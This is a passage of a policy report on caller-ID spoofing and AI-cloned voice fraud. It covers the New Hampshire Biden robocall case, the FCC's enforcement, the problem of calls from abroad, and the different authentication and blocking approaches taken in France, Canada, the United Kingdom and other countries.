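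In February 2024, Lingo told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls with A-level attestation. In March, it said that it had verified the number through its contract with Life. The FCC's *Order* (2024) supports the second explanation. It contains a later settlement in which Lingo admitted that it had followed its policy and relied on Life's certification.

Lingo said publicly that it had complied with federal rules and industry standards. The SHAKEN standard gives this claim some support, because it mentions a "business agreement" as one way to establish that a customer may use a number. FCC commissioner Nathan Simington thought Lingo had probably met the industry's standards and objected that the FCC was using a fine to make a new rule. Brendan Carr, then also a commissioner, warned against making rules this way.

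The FCC majority replied that a blanket form which leaves all the checking to the customer cannot verify anything. The majority's reading of "verified" is the more natural one, but Simington had a point about fair warning, since the FCC had left the details to the industry. He asked for clear standards immediately, and the FCC proposed them two years later, in May 2026, when Carr was chairman.

### Tracing the calls

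Kramer told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because he had spoofed the number, but investigators had Kramer's name 17 days after the calls.

| Date in 2024 | Days after the calls | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| 22 January | 1 | Sullivan reports the calls to New Hampshire's attorney general |
| 31 January | 10 | The phone industry's traceback group answers an FCC subpoena, naming Lingo as an originating company and Life as its customer |
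| 6 February | 16 | The FCC orders Lingo to stop carrying illegal robocalls, and state officials send similar demands to Life |
| 7 February | 17 | Life names Voice Broadcasting and Kramer |
| 23 February | 33 | The magician goes public |
| 26 February | 36 | Kramer publicly accepts responsibility |

The traceback group may have found Lingo some days before it answered the subpoena. The FCC announced that other phone companies could refuse all of Lingo's traffic if Lingo did not act within 48 hours, and Lingo replied the next day.

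Lingo's signatures identified it as the signer, but the FCC doesn't say in its accounts of the investigation whether anyone used them to find the company. The FCC's *Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) says that tracebacks in general rely "in part" on STIR/SHAKEN information, so the signatures probably helped in this case.

In any case, they could lead only as far as Lingo. Investigators learned about Life from Lingo and about Kramer from Life. A faster trace could not have stopped the calls either, because they were over within about an hour. Voters had to get any warning before the primary from other sources, such as news reports or the White House, which confirmed on 22 January that the message was fake.

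### Fines and a settlement

In September 2024 the FCC fined Kramer $6 million under the Truth in Caller ID Act, which forbids spoofing with intent to defraud or cause harm. The FCC set a penalty of $1,000 for each of the 3,000 calls its staff had checked, then doubled the total because Kramer had acted deliberately and done substantial harm.

For Lingo, the FCC had proposed $2 million in May, or $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls that its staff had verified. Lingo settled in August for half that amount, payable in four instalments over a year, and agreed to change how it signed calls and vetted customers:

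- Lingo may give an A only if it supplied the displayed number to the caller itself.
- Customers who buy the kind of service that Life used must document their identity, address and line of business. Lingo must also confirm that no court or agency has found them in breach of robocall law.
- Before Lingo carries calls for another phone company, it must confirm that the company has answered traceback requests on time for the past year.
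- Lingo may not accept cash, gift cards or cryptocurrency as payment for calls.

The rule on A attestations would have prevented the false ones in this case, because Sullivan's number came from another company. The rule is stricter than the industry standard, and it denies A attestations to some honest callers. If Riverside Clinic got its number from another company and made its calls through Lingo, Lingo could no longer sign them at A, even if the clinic could prove the number was its own.

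### The criminal trial and the civil suit

New Hampshire prosecuted Kramer for voter suppression and impersonating a candidate, but a jury acquitted him on all 22 counts in June 2025. Kramer admitted organising the calls and testified that he had wanted to draw attention to the dangers of AI. As Ramer (2025) reports in *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*, Kramer argued that the voter-suppression law did not apply because the national party had not sanctioned the primary. His lawyers added that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate. The acquittal probably reflects the wording of the state's election laws, since nobody disputed who was behind the calls.

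The League of Women Voters and three voters who received the call had meanwhile sued Kramer and the three companies. The three voters had recognised the message as fake and voted anyway. In its *Order* (2025), the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire let the case go ahead, holding that an unsuccessful attempt to intimidate voters can still break the law. Lingo left the case by agreement in March 2025. Life and Voice Broadcasting accepted a consent judgment, which the court approved in May.

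Kramer never answered the suit, so the court treated the factual claims against him as true and entered a default judgment. His acquittal did not protect him, because the civil claims rested on other laws and required less proof. In the US District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025), the magistrate calculated that each voter was due $500 under federal robocall law and $2,000 under two state laws, and recommended tripling the total to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. The judge agreed and also banned Kramer from repeating the conduct anywhere in the country.

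Kramer has said he will not pay the $22,500 he owes the voters or the $6 million he owes the FCC, according to the Associated Press' *Political consultant defies court order in lawsuit over AI robocalls*. The last of Lingo's four instalments was due in August 2025, but it is unclear whether the company has paid them all.

### The ruling on AI voices

The Telephone Consumer Protection Act restricts calls that use "an artificial or prerecorded voice". With certain exemptions, callers need the recipient's prior consent to deliver a message to a home line using such a voice. On 8 February 2024, 18 days after the New Hampshire calls, the FCC ruled unanimously that these restrictions cover voices generated by current AI.

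The ruling made little difference to the New Hampshire case. Kramer's message was a recording, which the Act already covered, and the FCC fined him for spoofing the number. The ruling matters more for AI systems that hold a conversation, since a company might otherwise have argued that a voice that answers questions is neither artificial nor prerecorded. Jessica Rosenworcel, then chair of the FCC, said the ruling gave state attorneys general the right to pursue the people behind such calls and seek damages. Companies may still use AI voices to call people who have agreed to it.

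The ruling offers almost no protection against an impostor who calls one person. It is debatable whether someone speaking live through a voice converter is using an artificial voice, in the Act's words, "to deliver a message". Even if the Act applies, a fraudster will not ask for the consent it requires. The person who answers cannot tell whether the caller has complied, and cannot sue without identifying the caller.

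In August 2024 the FCC went further and proposed that callers disclose their use of AI-generated voices. The proposal's status is unclear. The Associated Press reports that the agency was still developing AI rules when Donald Trump won the presidential election in November, and that it has since shown signs of moving towards looser regulation.

### What a correct attestation would have changed

STIR/SHAKEN failed the people who answered the New Hampshire calls, because Lingo gave A-level attestations to thousands of calls that displayed someone else's number. Lingo's checks were at fault, not the cryptography. The FCC says the false attestations made other phone companies less likely to block the calls or flag them as suspicious. This is plausible, but the FCC doesn't estimate how many calls got through as a result. If Lingo had given the calls a B, some companies might have labelled them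 as spam, but many calls would probably still have reached voters, because a B alone is not a reason to block a call.

The system did better at holding Lingo to account. By signing at A, Lingo made a specific statement about each call, which the FCC could show to be false and penalise. Without the signatures, the FCC might still have traced the calls to Lingo, but it could not have charged the company with false attestation. Although the settlement came seven months after the primary, it changed Lingo's practice and may make other phone companies more careful.

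A correct attestation would still not have verified the voice. If Kramer had rented a New Hampshire number from Lingo in his own name, Lingo could have signed his calls with an A-level attestation even under the terms of the settlement. The FCC has separate rules for attestation and artificial voices, and in its May 2026 proposals on attestation it set aside the rules on artificial voices as "not relevant to the discussion".

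Using his own number would still have had disadvantages for Kramer. The FCC thinks he probably realised that the message would be less effective without Sullivan's number, and investigators could have found him more easily. An unfamiliar number may be much less of a disadvantage to an impostor who imitates a relative on a live call, because the impostor can use the cloned voice to claim to have lost their phone.

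## Calls that enter the United States from abroad

Investigators could follow the New Hampshire calls from Lingo back to Steve Kramer because the companies involved were in the United States and answered the authorities' questions. A call from abroad usually enters the US network through a company that has never dealt with the caller and can sign the call only with a C, the lowest attestation level. The FCC has proposed labelling calls from abroad and has asked whether to forbid them from displaying US numbers. Neither measure would reliably catch callers abroad who use equipment or phone accounts inside the United States.

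### From a foreign carrier to a US gateway

Suppose a fraudster abroad clones the voice of a receptionist at Riverside Clinic and calls Anna, showing the clinic's number on her caller ID. The fraudster's phone company doesn't check the number and passes the call to a wholesale carrier, which may pass it to another. Wholesalers often choose routes to save money or avoid congestion, so two calls from the same person may go through different companies and countries.

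Eventually the call reaches a gateway provider, a US company that takes calls directly from a foreign company and passes them to another US company. The provider can see the number displayed, the number dialled and which company delivered the call, but it may not know where the call began.

The gateway did not originate the call and has no relationship with the caller, so it has to sign the call with C-level attestation, even if it could confirm that the caller had a right to use the displayed number.

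Anna learns very little from a C-level attestation. Her phone may show a tick for an A-level call but is unlikely to show anything for a C-level one. The FCC's *Ninth Further Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2025) explains that calls at B or C "are not necessarily spoofed" but lack the assurance of an A.

### Why lawful calls look the same

If Anna rings home from a holiday in Spain, the Spanish network may send her call through wholesale carriers to a US gateway. Like the fraudster's call, hers reaches the gateway from a foreign company and displays a US number. The same happens if the clinic hires a call centre in Manila and lets it display the clinic's number.

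Anna's phone company could help verify her call because it knows whether her phone is abroad, but the gateway would have to query the company while the call was being set up. In 2025 the FCC was still asking phone companies whether they could distinguish roaming customers' calls from other foreign calls. The call centre's calls are harder to verify because its right to use the number depends on a private agreement with the clinic.

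### What gateways must do now

A gateway must sign any unsigned call that displays a US number before passing it on over an internet-based link. The signature helps with traceback because it shows which company let the call into the country. To trace the call back past the gateway, investigators depend on foreign companies to answer their questions, and the FCC acknowledges that finding scammers abroad and taking legal action against them is difficult.

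Gateways also have to answer traceback requests and accept calls only from companies listed in the Robocall Mitigation Database. The FCC requires them to take "reasonable and effective steps" to ensure that their suppliers don't use them to bring in "a high volume of illegal traffic". Because that standard depends on volume, a supplier would not breach it by sending a single call in a cloned voice.

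The FCC's May 2026 plan to block unsigned calls would not stop the fraudster either. It would require companies to block calls that arrive over internet-based links with a US number but no signature. It exempts gateways because the FCC does not want them to block unsigned calls they may receive from foreign companies. The gateway would receive the fraudster's unsigned call and sign it at C, so the rule would not require the companies after it to block the call. The plan would mainly expose gateways that failed to sign.

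### Labelling foreign calls

In October 2025 the FCC proposed that gateways mark every call from abroad. The companies that carry the call from there would pass the mark on, and the recipient's phone company would send the recipient's phone an indication that the call came from outside the United States. Companies that use software to block suspected robocalls would also have to take foreign origin into account.

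Such a label could have warned Anna, because a call that displays her local clinic's number but comes from abroad is suspicious, however convincing the voice is. The gateway would not need to judge the voice or whether the caller had the right to use the number.

Getting the mark to Anna's phone is harder. The FCC suggested using the origin code in the signed token, but each company assigns its own codes, so a code that meant "foreign" at one company might identify a data centre at another. According to the FCC, CTIA, which represents the wireless industry, cited comments by ATIS and Verizon in urging the agency not to require this use of the code. A standard set of codes would solve that problem, but non-IP equipment would still drop the mark along with the signature.

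The label would also appear on calls Anna made on holiday and on calls from the clinic's call centre in Manila. If people learned to ignore calls from abroad, honest callers would suffer. The FCC asked whether to exempt roaming customers, but an exemption would work only if companies could reliably identify them.

### Banning US numbers on foreign calls

The FCC also asked whether to forbid callers abroad from displaying a US number in place of their own, even when they have permission to use it. Another option would be to reserve an area code for calls from abroad. Gateways would then block foreign calls that displayed any other US number.

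A strict block would protect Anna better than a label, because the fraudster could no longer display the clinic's number through a gateway. But the call centre in Manila could no longer display the number that patients recognise. The block would also need exceptions for roaming customers, and it would have to account for Canada and much of the Caribbean, which share the +1 country code with the United States.

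Somos, which administers North American phone numbers, proposed a different test to the FCC. A caller's location would not count against a call if an authorised US company signed it and took responsibility for it. This would be fairer to overseas call centres, but it would protect Anna only if the signing company checked the caller's right to the number, and many false A-level attestations come from companies that don't check.

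When the FCC made these suggestions, it also asked how many calls enter the country each year, how many display a US number, and how many of those do so unlawfully. Without these figures, it is hard to compare the fraud a ban would prevent with the legitimate calls it would disrupt.

The FCC has aims besides preventing fraud. It asked whether a ban would bring jobs back to the United States. In March 2026 the FCC (2026) sought views on letting customers transfer a call to a US call centre, and on using bonds or fees to prevent robocalls. It also suggested limiting the percentage of calls that go to overseas centres. These measures would affect honest businesses most, since fraudsters would have no reason to obey them.

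By late November 2026 the FCC had apparently adopted neither the label nor the ban. The rules it had adopted mostly concerned who can obtain US numbers, such as the November decision on three Chinese carriers. In its December 2025 order, it also required internet phone companies that already had direct access to numbers to report their foreign ownership. Neither decision stops a foreign company from delivering a call that displays somebody else's number.

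### Vetting foreign suppliers

The stricter vetting that the FCC proposed in May 2026 would also cover the foreign companies that send calls to gateways. The FCC asked whether gateways' contracts should require foreign companies to vet their own customers and suppliers.

In October 2025 the FCC had asked about going further, with a chain of agreements in which each company would accept calls only from companies that promised to help with traceback and to demand the same promise from their own suppliers. It also asked how many companies back such a chain could reach. The gateway provider can stop doing business with the wholesaler that sends it calls directly, but it may never learn which phone company served the fraudster. If the wholesaler also carries many legitimate calls, cutting it off would be expensive for both companies.

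### Foreign callers who look domestic

A caller abroad can avoid the gateway by sending speech over the internet to a SIM box in the United States, which then makes an ordinary mobile call. To the mobile carrier, the call appears to begin at the box. This method doesn't let the fraudster display the clinic's number, but it would suit someone who uses a cloned voice to pose as a relative with a new phone.

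Evidence of how widely criminals use SIM boxes is patchy. Altwlkany and colleagues cite an INTERPOL operation in which South African authorities arrested 40 people and seized more than 1,000 SIM cards. That many cards suggests bulk calling or messaging, but the seizure does not show how many calls to the United States pass through SIM boxes.

A foreign caller can also use an American phone company. The American Bankers Association and other groups told the FCC that most illegal calls begin inside the United States. According to data from the association's consultant, illegal callers typically set up a US phone company to place the calls. When someone answers, a second call over the internet connects that person to a scammer overseas. The industry's traceback group has also found companies that claim to be American but appear to be abroad.

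| How a caller abroad reaches Anna | Number displayed | Likely attestation | Would a gateway mark the call as foreign? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign carriers and a US gateway | Any number | C, if it is a US number | Yes |
| A SIM box in the United States | The number of a card in the box | A | No |
| An account with a US internet phone company | Usually a rented US number | A or B | No |
| A second call joined to one that a US company placed | A number the US company accepts | A or B | No |

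The bankers making this claim want tighter rules, and the FCC gives no percentage. But the claim is plausible, because calls routed domestically can receive a better attestation. If it is right, labels and number bans at the gateway would miss most illegal calls. Japan may be different. Altwlkany and colleagues report that international calls made up about 80 per cent of fraud calls there in the first half of 2025.

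Stricter gateways would probably push more fraudsters towards domestic routes. This could still help investigators, because a SIM box has to be physically in the country and a phone company needs registrations and bank accounts. US authorities can seize equipment and question account holders more easily at home than abroad.

### Unwanted calls in 65 countries

In June 2026, Altwlkany and colleagues at the communications company Infobip published a study comparing unwanted calls across countries. They used a honeypot, a set of phone numbers kept only to attract and record such calls. On a typical day it contained about 12,000 US numbers and 102,000 numbers from other countries. The honeypot ran from June 2025 to February 2026, with a long break in the summer and a short one in November.

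For most of the analysis, the system rejected each call and recorded the number displayed, the number called and the time. The team discarded displayed numbers that appeared only once, since these were more likely to be misdials. That left 8.7 million calls to 65 countries.

US numbers received 95.1 per cent of the calls, or 693 calls for each available US number compared with about four for each number elsewhere. The exact ratio is uncertain because the US numbers changed during the study. Calls reached about 240,000 different US numbers, although only about 12,000 were available at a time, and some callers may have been trying to reach previous owners. Even so, the difference is large enough to suggest that the United States has an unusually serious problem.

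In 89.9 per cent of the calls, the displayed number and the number called belonged to the same country. The paper calls this strong evidence that robocallers spoof local numbers. But a SIM box or an American telemarketer calling Americans from a genuine US number would produce the same pattern. Of the calls to US numbers that displayed a foreign number, 43 per cent displayed a Nigerian one, but callers may have spoofed those too. The study therefore can't establish how many calls came from abroad.

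Only 119 of about 574,000 displayed numbers appeared in both the US and the international records. The paper concludes that almost entirely separate operations target the two groups. This is possible, but a single operation could also display different local numbers in each country.

The recordings provide better evidence of organised campaigns. In a second mode, the system answered calls, warned callers that it would record them and gave them five seconds to hang up. The team grouped displayed numbers that had called the same honeypot number within 24 hours, then used software to score how similar their messages were. For US calls, the average similarity was 0.73 within groups and 0.52 between groups. For calls elsewhere, the averages were 0.63 and 0.48. Campaigns therefore seem to use many numbers at once, which makes blocking individual numbers less effective.

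The honeypot recorded mass calling. An impostor targeting a particular family would have no reason to call one of the honeypot's numbers, so the study provides little evidence of how often people abroad make live calls in cloned voices.

### Trusting another country's signatures

Gateway providers would have to guess less if foreign companies could sign calls in a way that US companies trusted. Canada is an obvious partner because its regulator has required STIR/SHAKEN since November 2021.

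Suppose a clinic in Toronto calls Anna, and its phone company signs the call at attestation level A. Anna's phone company can check that the signature matches the certificate, but the certificate comes from a certification authority on Canada's approved list, which Anna's company does not use. Without an agreement between the two countries, her company has no more reason to trust that certificate than one made by a fraudster.

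The two systems could solve this by sharing their lists of approved certification authorities, so that software in each country accepts certificates from both. They would also need to share information about revoked certificates. ATIS has written a standard for cross-border authentication, and in August 2024 it announced a trial with iconectiv, Bandwidth and Microsoft, according to the FCC.

Sharing a list also requires trust in the people who compiled it. If a foreign governance body approved a careless certification authority, fraudsters might obtain certificates and make calls that US phones would display as verified. STI-GA, the US Governance Authority, therefore reviews the policies of any foreign body that wants to connect its system. That body must follow the ATIS standards, and an outside agency will run background checks on it and the people who set it up.

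The work with Canada began with calls going there from the United States. During 2025 STI-GA and its administrator agreed on the requirements for a system that would let phone companies in Canada and elsewhere check signed US calls automatically. They expected it to be ready early in 2026. It would be useful in Canada, where Altwlkany and colleagues found that 96 per cent of the foreign numbers displayed on calls to their honeypot were American.

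A foreign governance body has to apply and pass the vetting before US companies can trust foreign signatures. STI-GA expected at least one application in 2026. No country appears to have joined by May, when the FCC was still discussing what would happen "if it is implemented". It is unclear whether any joined later in the year. The FCC also questioned whether US authorities would have the power to act against foreign companies that misused the system.

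Foreign phone companies can take part in the US system. In 2025 STI-GA decided not to exclude companies because of their location, provided they use their certificates to sign only calls from US numbers. The company that serves the clinic's call centre in Manila could then sign the centre's calls from US numbers itself, and it would know more about the caller than a gateway does. But it would be harder to punish for a false attestation, and in May the FCC asked whether to stop STI-GA from giving permits to foreign companies.

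Most foreign carriers have little to gain from signing calls. If a carrier in Portugal pays for the software and certificates, US companies still can't rely on its signatures unless Portugal's system has joined theirs, and any non-IP link on the way will remove the signature. The carrier's customers get no better treatment than those of a rival that doesn't sign, and signing makes the carrier easier to trace.

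The FCC could change this by requiring gateways to block calls that display US numbers unless they carry a signature the gateway can verify, an idea it raised in October 2025. Foreign carriers would then have to sign these calls to get them through. Until they did, gateways would also block calls from Americans phoning home from abroad.

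## What other countries chose: signing, blocking or neither

France and Canada require phone companies to sign calls, as the United States does, and French companies must also cut off calls that fail the check. Reports of spoofing in France more than doubled in the first full year that companies cut off unsigned calls. In 2024, the United Kingdom decided against signing, and it instead blocks most calls from abroad that display British landline numbers. Blocking worked quickly, but fraudsters seem to have switched to mobile numbers, which are harder to block.

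These countries can be compared only roughly, because regulators introduced several measures at once and the data differ. France counts complaints, British phone companies count blocked calls, and Canada asked its phone companies how many calls they signed.

### France: sign the call or cut it off

A French law of July 2020 requires the phone company where a call starts to make sure that the customer holds the displayed number or has the holder's consent, according to *Décision no 2026-0113-RDPI* (2026) from Arcep, the country's telecoms regulator. That company must also sign the call to confirm this. Any company that later carries the call must cut it off if it displays a French number without a valid signature.

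The signing system is an application of STIR/SHAKEN called MAN, from the French for "number authentication mechanism". The cut-off rule gives companies a much stronger reason to sign than they have in the United States, where most unsigned calls still get through. A French company that didn't sign would soon get complaints from customers whose calls had failed. By December 2025 almost every French operator was using the system, according to Arcep's *Keeping consumers informed and better protected, efficient number management* (2025).

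The law took effect in July 2023, but companies did not begin cutting off unsigned calls to landlines until October 2024 and to mobiles until January 2025. Arcep received 531 reports of number spoofing in 2023, 8,500 in 2024 and more than 19,000 in 2025.

These figures are a poor measure of how much spoofing there is, so they do not establish that the new rules failed. Arcep (2026) cautions that the reports it receives are not statistically representative. Most of the spoofing reports come from people who get angry calls because a stranger has displayed their number. A fraudster who displays an unassigned number causes no such complaint. If the new rules pushed fraudsters towards real subscribers' numbers, complaints could rise even while spoofing fell. But a large fall in spoofing seems unlikely, since Arcep (2026) also reports that unwanted calls of all kinds increased in 2025.

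Arcep suspects that some companies sign spoofed numbers and that others carry calls they should cut off. In January 2026 it opened an enquiry into every company it has allocated French numbers to. Arcep's *Lutte contre les appels frauduleux* (2026) describes fraudsters as quick to find ways round the rules. MAN is supposed to identify the company where a call began, but Arcep said it could not know in advance which companies had handled the spoofed calls.

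Fraudsters abroad could display French mobile numbers because phone companies could not always distinguish them from travelling customers and let both through. Since January 2026, the companies have had to hide the number on these calls if they can't authenticate it, and the recipient's phone shows "No caller ID". At the end of 2025, newer roaming technology authenticated more than 80 per cent of calls from French customers abroad, so fewer than one in five of those calls should have their number hidden.

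Arcep also recommends hiding the caller's number when a call crosses equipment too old to pass on a signature. Hiding the number removes most of its value to a fraudster without cutting off an honest caller. The company must preserve the original signature and tell Arcep what it is doing about the equipment.

Arcep also tightened the check at the start of the call. A company that lets customers choose which number to display must now keep a list of the numbers each customer may use, and its equipment must block calls that show any other number. The blanket promise that Lingo accepted before the New Hampshire robocalls would not meet this rule.

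Scammers have continued to spoof official numbers. *Des escrocs usurpent le numéro de commissariats pour piéger… les policiers* (Loupia, 2026) describes callers who posed as officers from a neighbouring police station and asked real officers to release an immobilised vehicle. The station's number appeared on the screen and a siren sounded in the background. If that number was a landline, as seems likely, MAN should have stopped the call unless a company had signed it falsely. The national police leadership told officers to hang up and call the station back on a number they had found themselves. Calling back works because a spoofer can display the station's number but does not receive calls made to it.

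### Canada: a mandate with few public results

Canada's STIR/SHAKEN mandate required phone companies to report their progress twice a year to the regulator, the CRTC. CRTC (2025) lists the data the regulator wanted, including the percentage of outgoing internet-based calls that each company signed.

That percentage can be misleading because it leaves out calls that don't start on an internet-based network. If half of a company's calls start on old equipment and it signs all the others, it could report 100 per cent. The figure also doesn't show how many signatures reached the other end, although companies had to report separately on the calls they verified.

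The CRTC then told companies not to file the report due in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *CRTC Suspends Semi-Annual STIR/SHAKEN Status Reports*. It later replaced the half-yearly reports with targeted inquiries and, for companies new to the system, simplified annual reports, according to The CommLaw Group's *CRTC Replaces Semi-Annual STIR/SHAKEN Reports With Targeted Inquiries*. Companies must still sign calls, but it is unclear what share of Canadian calls arrive signed or whether spoofing has fallen.

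Altwlkany and colleagues conclude that signing has "frankly, not been effective" in either the United States or Canada. They blame calls from abroad and older equipment. That explanation fits the US record, but little of the evidence comes from Canada.

In March 2026 the CRTC required all companies that provide voice services to take part in traceback (CRTC, 2026). Finding the source of a call may still not lead to a prosecution. Steven Harroun told the Standing Committee on Industry and Technology that the CRTC has no mandate to investigate possible crimes and shares information with the police only in limited circumstances (Harroun, 2026).

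### Why Britain decided against signing

In April 2023 Ofcom, the British telecoms regulator, asked for views on a system much like the French one. Phone companies would sign almost all calls from British numbers and by default refuse calls without a signature. Consumer groups mostly liked the idea, but phone companies doubted it would work. Ofcom decided not to proceed for the time being, and gives its reasons in *Calling Line Identification (CLI) authentication assessment and future roadmap* (2024).

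Calls from abroad were the main problem. The phone company TalkTalk investigated known scam calls and found that the vast majority had come from international carriers. A British gateway could sign such a call, but TalkTalk pointed out that the signature would show only which company had let the call into the country. BT added that any enforcement would come after the fraudster had reached the victim.

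Ofcom also expected signing to be complex, expensive and slow to introduce. Even with signing, calls from abroad that showed British mobile numbers would have needed a separate check. Jersey, Guernsey and the Isle of Man share Britain's country code but are outside Ofcom's authority. A strict rule might have cut off islanders' calls to Britain, and an exemption would have given fraudsters a way in.

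Hopes for an international system were also fading. Ireland's regulator said in June 2023 that it would not propose STIR/SHAKEN, because the standard depends on internet-based networks.

A team at Warwick University saw a conflict of interest in letting British phone companies run a body that could expel foreign competitors. Comms Council UK (2023), a trade body, warned that signing might strengthen the largest companies, cause too much blocking and lead people to rely too heavily on "authenticated" calls.

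Phone companies would have had to pay for signing, so they naturally preferred cheaper measures. But their main objection was sound, as the C-level signatures that US gateways add to foreign calls have shown. Ofcom said it might reconsider signing if other measures didn't reduce scam calls quickly enough.

### Blocking landline numbers at the border

Every British call carries two numbers. The Presentation Number appears on the recipient's screen, and phone companies use the Network Number to identify where the call came from. The two are usually the same, but some honest callers, such as call centres, present a different one.

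In 2021 a British standards body published guidance on blocking calls that arrive from abroad with a British Network Number. A landline stays in one place, so a call from a British landline should rarely come from another country. Ofcom adopted this approach in guidance that took effect in May 2023.

A fraudster could get round the first version of Ofcom's guidance by changing only the Presentation Number, the one the victim sees, so Ofcom extended the guidance to that number from January 2025. Comms Council UK's *Ofcom updated CLI Guidance* (2024) notes that a limited number of uses remain exempt. Internet calling services based abroad can also use authorised routes that let British numbers through, according to Ofcom's *Tackling scam calls from abroad* (2026).

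After TalkTalk began blocking foreign calls with British Network Numbers, other than mobile numbers, its contact centres received about 60 per cent fewer calls. BT reported that it stopped up to a million calls a day in its first month of blocking and received very few complaints about legitimate calls being blocked. In 2026 the major phone companies were together blocking about 1 per cent of calls entering their networks.

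These are the companies' own figures, and a blocked caller can try again another way. Ofcom's surveys don't show whether people now get fewer scam calls overall, because their figures aren't comparable. In February 2026, 37 per cent of phone users said they had received a suspicious call in the previous three months, while the 2024 survey reported how many received one at least weekly.

BT was blocking such calls in 2022, before Ofcom's guidance took effect. It had good reason to start early, because a company that blocks calls at its own gateway protects its customers immediately, even if no other company does, whereas signing mainly helps other companies' customers.

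Border blocking can still miss calls from abroad. A foreign caller may find a company willing to bring the call in over a link meant for domestic traffic, where nobody applies the check. The check also doesn't cover calls that start inside Britain.

A simpler measure covers some of those domestic calls. Since 2019 Ofcom has shared a list of numbers that banks and public bodies use only to receive calls, such as those printed on the backs of bank cards. Phone companies can block any call that displays one of these numbers, wherever it comes from. The tax authority reported fewer scams using its numbers after adding them to the list. But a bank or clinic cannot list a number that it also uses to call people.

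### The switch to mobile numbers

The British blocking rules exempted mobile numbers so that travellers could ring home. BT suspected that fraudsters had started to exploit the exemption as early as 2022, when the number of calls it blocked began to fall. Other phone companies later made the same point, and Ofcom saw a similar change in its own monitoring.

In early 2026 Ofcom asked mobile operators how many calls arrived from abroad showing British mobile numbers, and how many calls their customers had made while travelling. The first figure was about six times the second, though individual operators' estimates ranged from four to thirteen times. Roughly five in six of the incoming calls were therefore unexplained.

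Some of the unexplained calls were legitimate, because internet calling services also use British mobile numbers from abroad. But Ofcom thinks criminals make tens or even hundreds of millions of calls a year with spoofed mobile numbers. BT has objected that there is no definitive evidence of how many scams result from these calls.

Spoofing a mobile number is especially useful to someone with a cloned voice. Suppose a fraudster abroad imitates a British woman's voice on a call to her mother and spoofs the woman's mobile number. The mother's phone matches the number to a contact and shows her daughter's name, so the voice and the screen seem to confirm each other.

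### Checking whether a customer is really abroad

To block the fraudster without blocking the daughter, phone companies need to know where she is. If she rings home from Spain over 4G or 5G, the Spanish network normally sends the call through her British operator, which recognises her as its customer and confirms her number as it connects the call. This arrangement, called home routing, makes her number difficult to fake.

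On older 2G and 3G networks, the foreign network may instead send the call through wholesale carriers to a British gateway. Her operator doesn't handle the call on the way, and the gateway receives only a British mobile number with the call. The gateway could check the number in one of the following ways.

| Method | How it works | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Home routing on 2G and 3G | The foreign network sends the call through the customer's own operator | Many foreign networks see no commercial reason to set it up |
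| Live query | The gateway asks the operator whether the customer is abroad | People keep their numbers when they change operator, so the gateway must first find the right one |
| Shared database | Operators keep a current list of customers abroad for gateways to search | The list shows who is away from home, so it needs strict security |

Ofcom names Oman, Poland and Saudi Arabia as countries that use live queries. They built these queries on existing arrangements between operators, which Britain lacks. Some countries also have fewer operators or license their gateways, so it is clear which companies have to take part.

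Live queries and databases have a further weakness, because they check where the customer is rather than where the call came from. If the daughter really is in Spain, a gateway using either method might accept a fraudster's call that displays her number. The fraudster could learn of her trip from her holiday photographs online. Home routing avoids the problem because her operator handles the call itself.

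Ofcom decided these checks would cost too much for a problem that will shrink as 2G and 3G disappear. From 15 July 2027, the first British company to receive a call from abroad with an unverified British mobile number must withhold the number. Home-routed 4G and 5G calls will still show the caller's number. Ofcom also dropped a plan to require home routing on older networks, because each operator would have had to negotiate with a large share of its several hundred foreign partners.

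Several phone companies say that withholding the number costs little, but some honest travellers will lose their caller ID, and phones that reject anonymous calls may block their calls. The consumer group Which? wanted a closer look at blocking the unverified calls, but Ofcom thought this risked cutting off too many real customers.

Ofcom's survey suggests that withholding the number will have a modest effect on whether people answer. In February 2026, 24 per cent of phone users said they were likely to answer an unfamiliar British mobile number, compared with 17 per cent for a withheld number and 8 per cent for a number with an unfamiliar foreign country code. A warning such as "potential scam" might deter more people, but Ofcom says phones and networks vary too much to display one reliably.

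The survey covered unfamiliar numbers, so it probably understates the benefit against impostors. The mother may still answer a withheld call, but her phone will no longer show it as coming from her daughter. Ofcom suggested in 2025 that its proposals might prevent losses of millions or tens of millions of pounds. It estimates phone scams of all kinds cost about £200 million a year.

### Prefixes and blocking totals

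Chile requires commercial calls to show their purpose but doesn't authenticate the number. Altwlkany and colleagues report that since August 2025 all commercial calls have had to carry a prefix of 600 if the customer already deals with the company, or 809 for unsolicited sales. People can recognise a sales call before answering, and the scheme needs no cryptography. But a fraudster can ignore the rule or, if phone companies don't check the displayed number, use the 600 prefix to pose as the victim's bank. The rule also doesn't apply to someone posing as a relative.

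China chose its own national caller-ID standard, effective November 2024, instead of STIR/SHAKEN. Chinese police reported intercepting 2.75 billion fraudulent calls in 2023, but that was before the standard existed.

Large totals of blocked or reported calls are a poor guide to which policy works, because they can rise when filters improve or when fraudsters make more calls. SK Telecom, South Korea's biggest mobile operator, said it blocked 250 million spam and scam calls in 2025. In Switzerland, people or companies had reported more than 148 million unwanted calls by early October 2026, and operators had blocked millions, according to Blick's *148 millions d'appels indésirables en Suisse en 2026* (2026).

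### Comparing signing with blocking

Supporters of border blocking argue that it provides most of the benefit of signing at a fraction of the cost. The cost argument is convincing because only the companies that bring calls into the country have to act, whereas signing depends on every company along the route. However, the size of the saving is unclear.

The benefit depends on how many spoofed calls come from abroad and how many blocked callers find another route. The table is based on the assumption that a border filter stops 90 per cent of the spoofed calls that reach it.

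| Share of spoofed calls from abroad | Reduction if no blocked callers switch | Reduction if half of them switch |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 72% | 36% |
| 50% | 45% | 23% |
| 20% | 18% | 9% |

Japan, where most fraud calls come from abroad, may be close to the first row, and TalkTalk's findings suggest that Britain was too. The United States could be closer to the last row if the American bankers are right that most illegal calls start there. A policy that works well in Britain might therefore achieve much less in the United States.

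Critics of border blocking reply that it does nothing about domestic spoofing. The French and British rules do treat those calls differently.

| Call | France | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|
| From abroad, spoofed landline number | Companies must cut it off | Gateways should block it |
| From abroad, unverified mobile number | Number hidden since January 2026 | Number withheld from July 2027 |
| From inside the country, spoofed number | Companies must cut it off unless someone has signed it | Depends mainly on checks by the company where it starts |
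| From a number the fraudster has rented | Gets through | Gets through |

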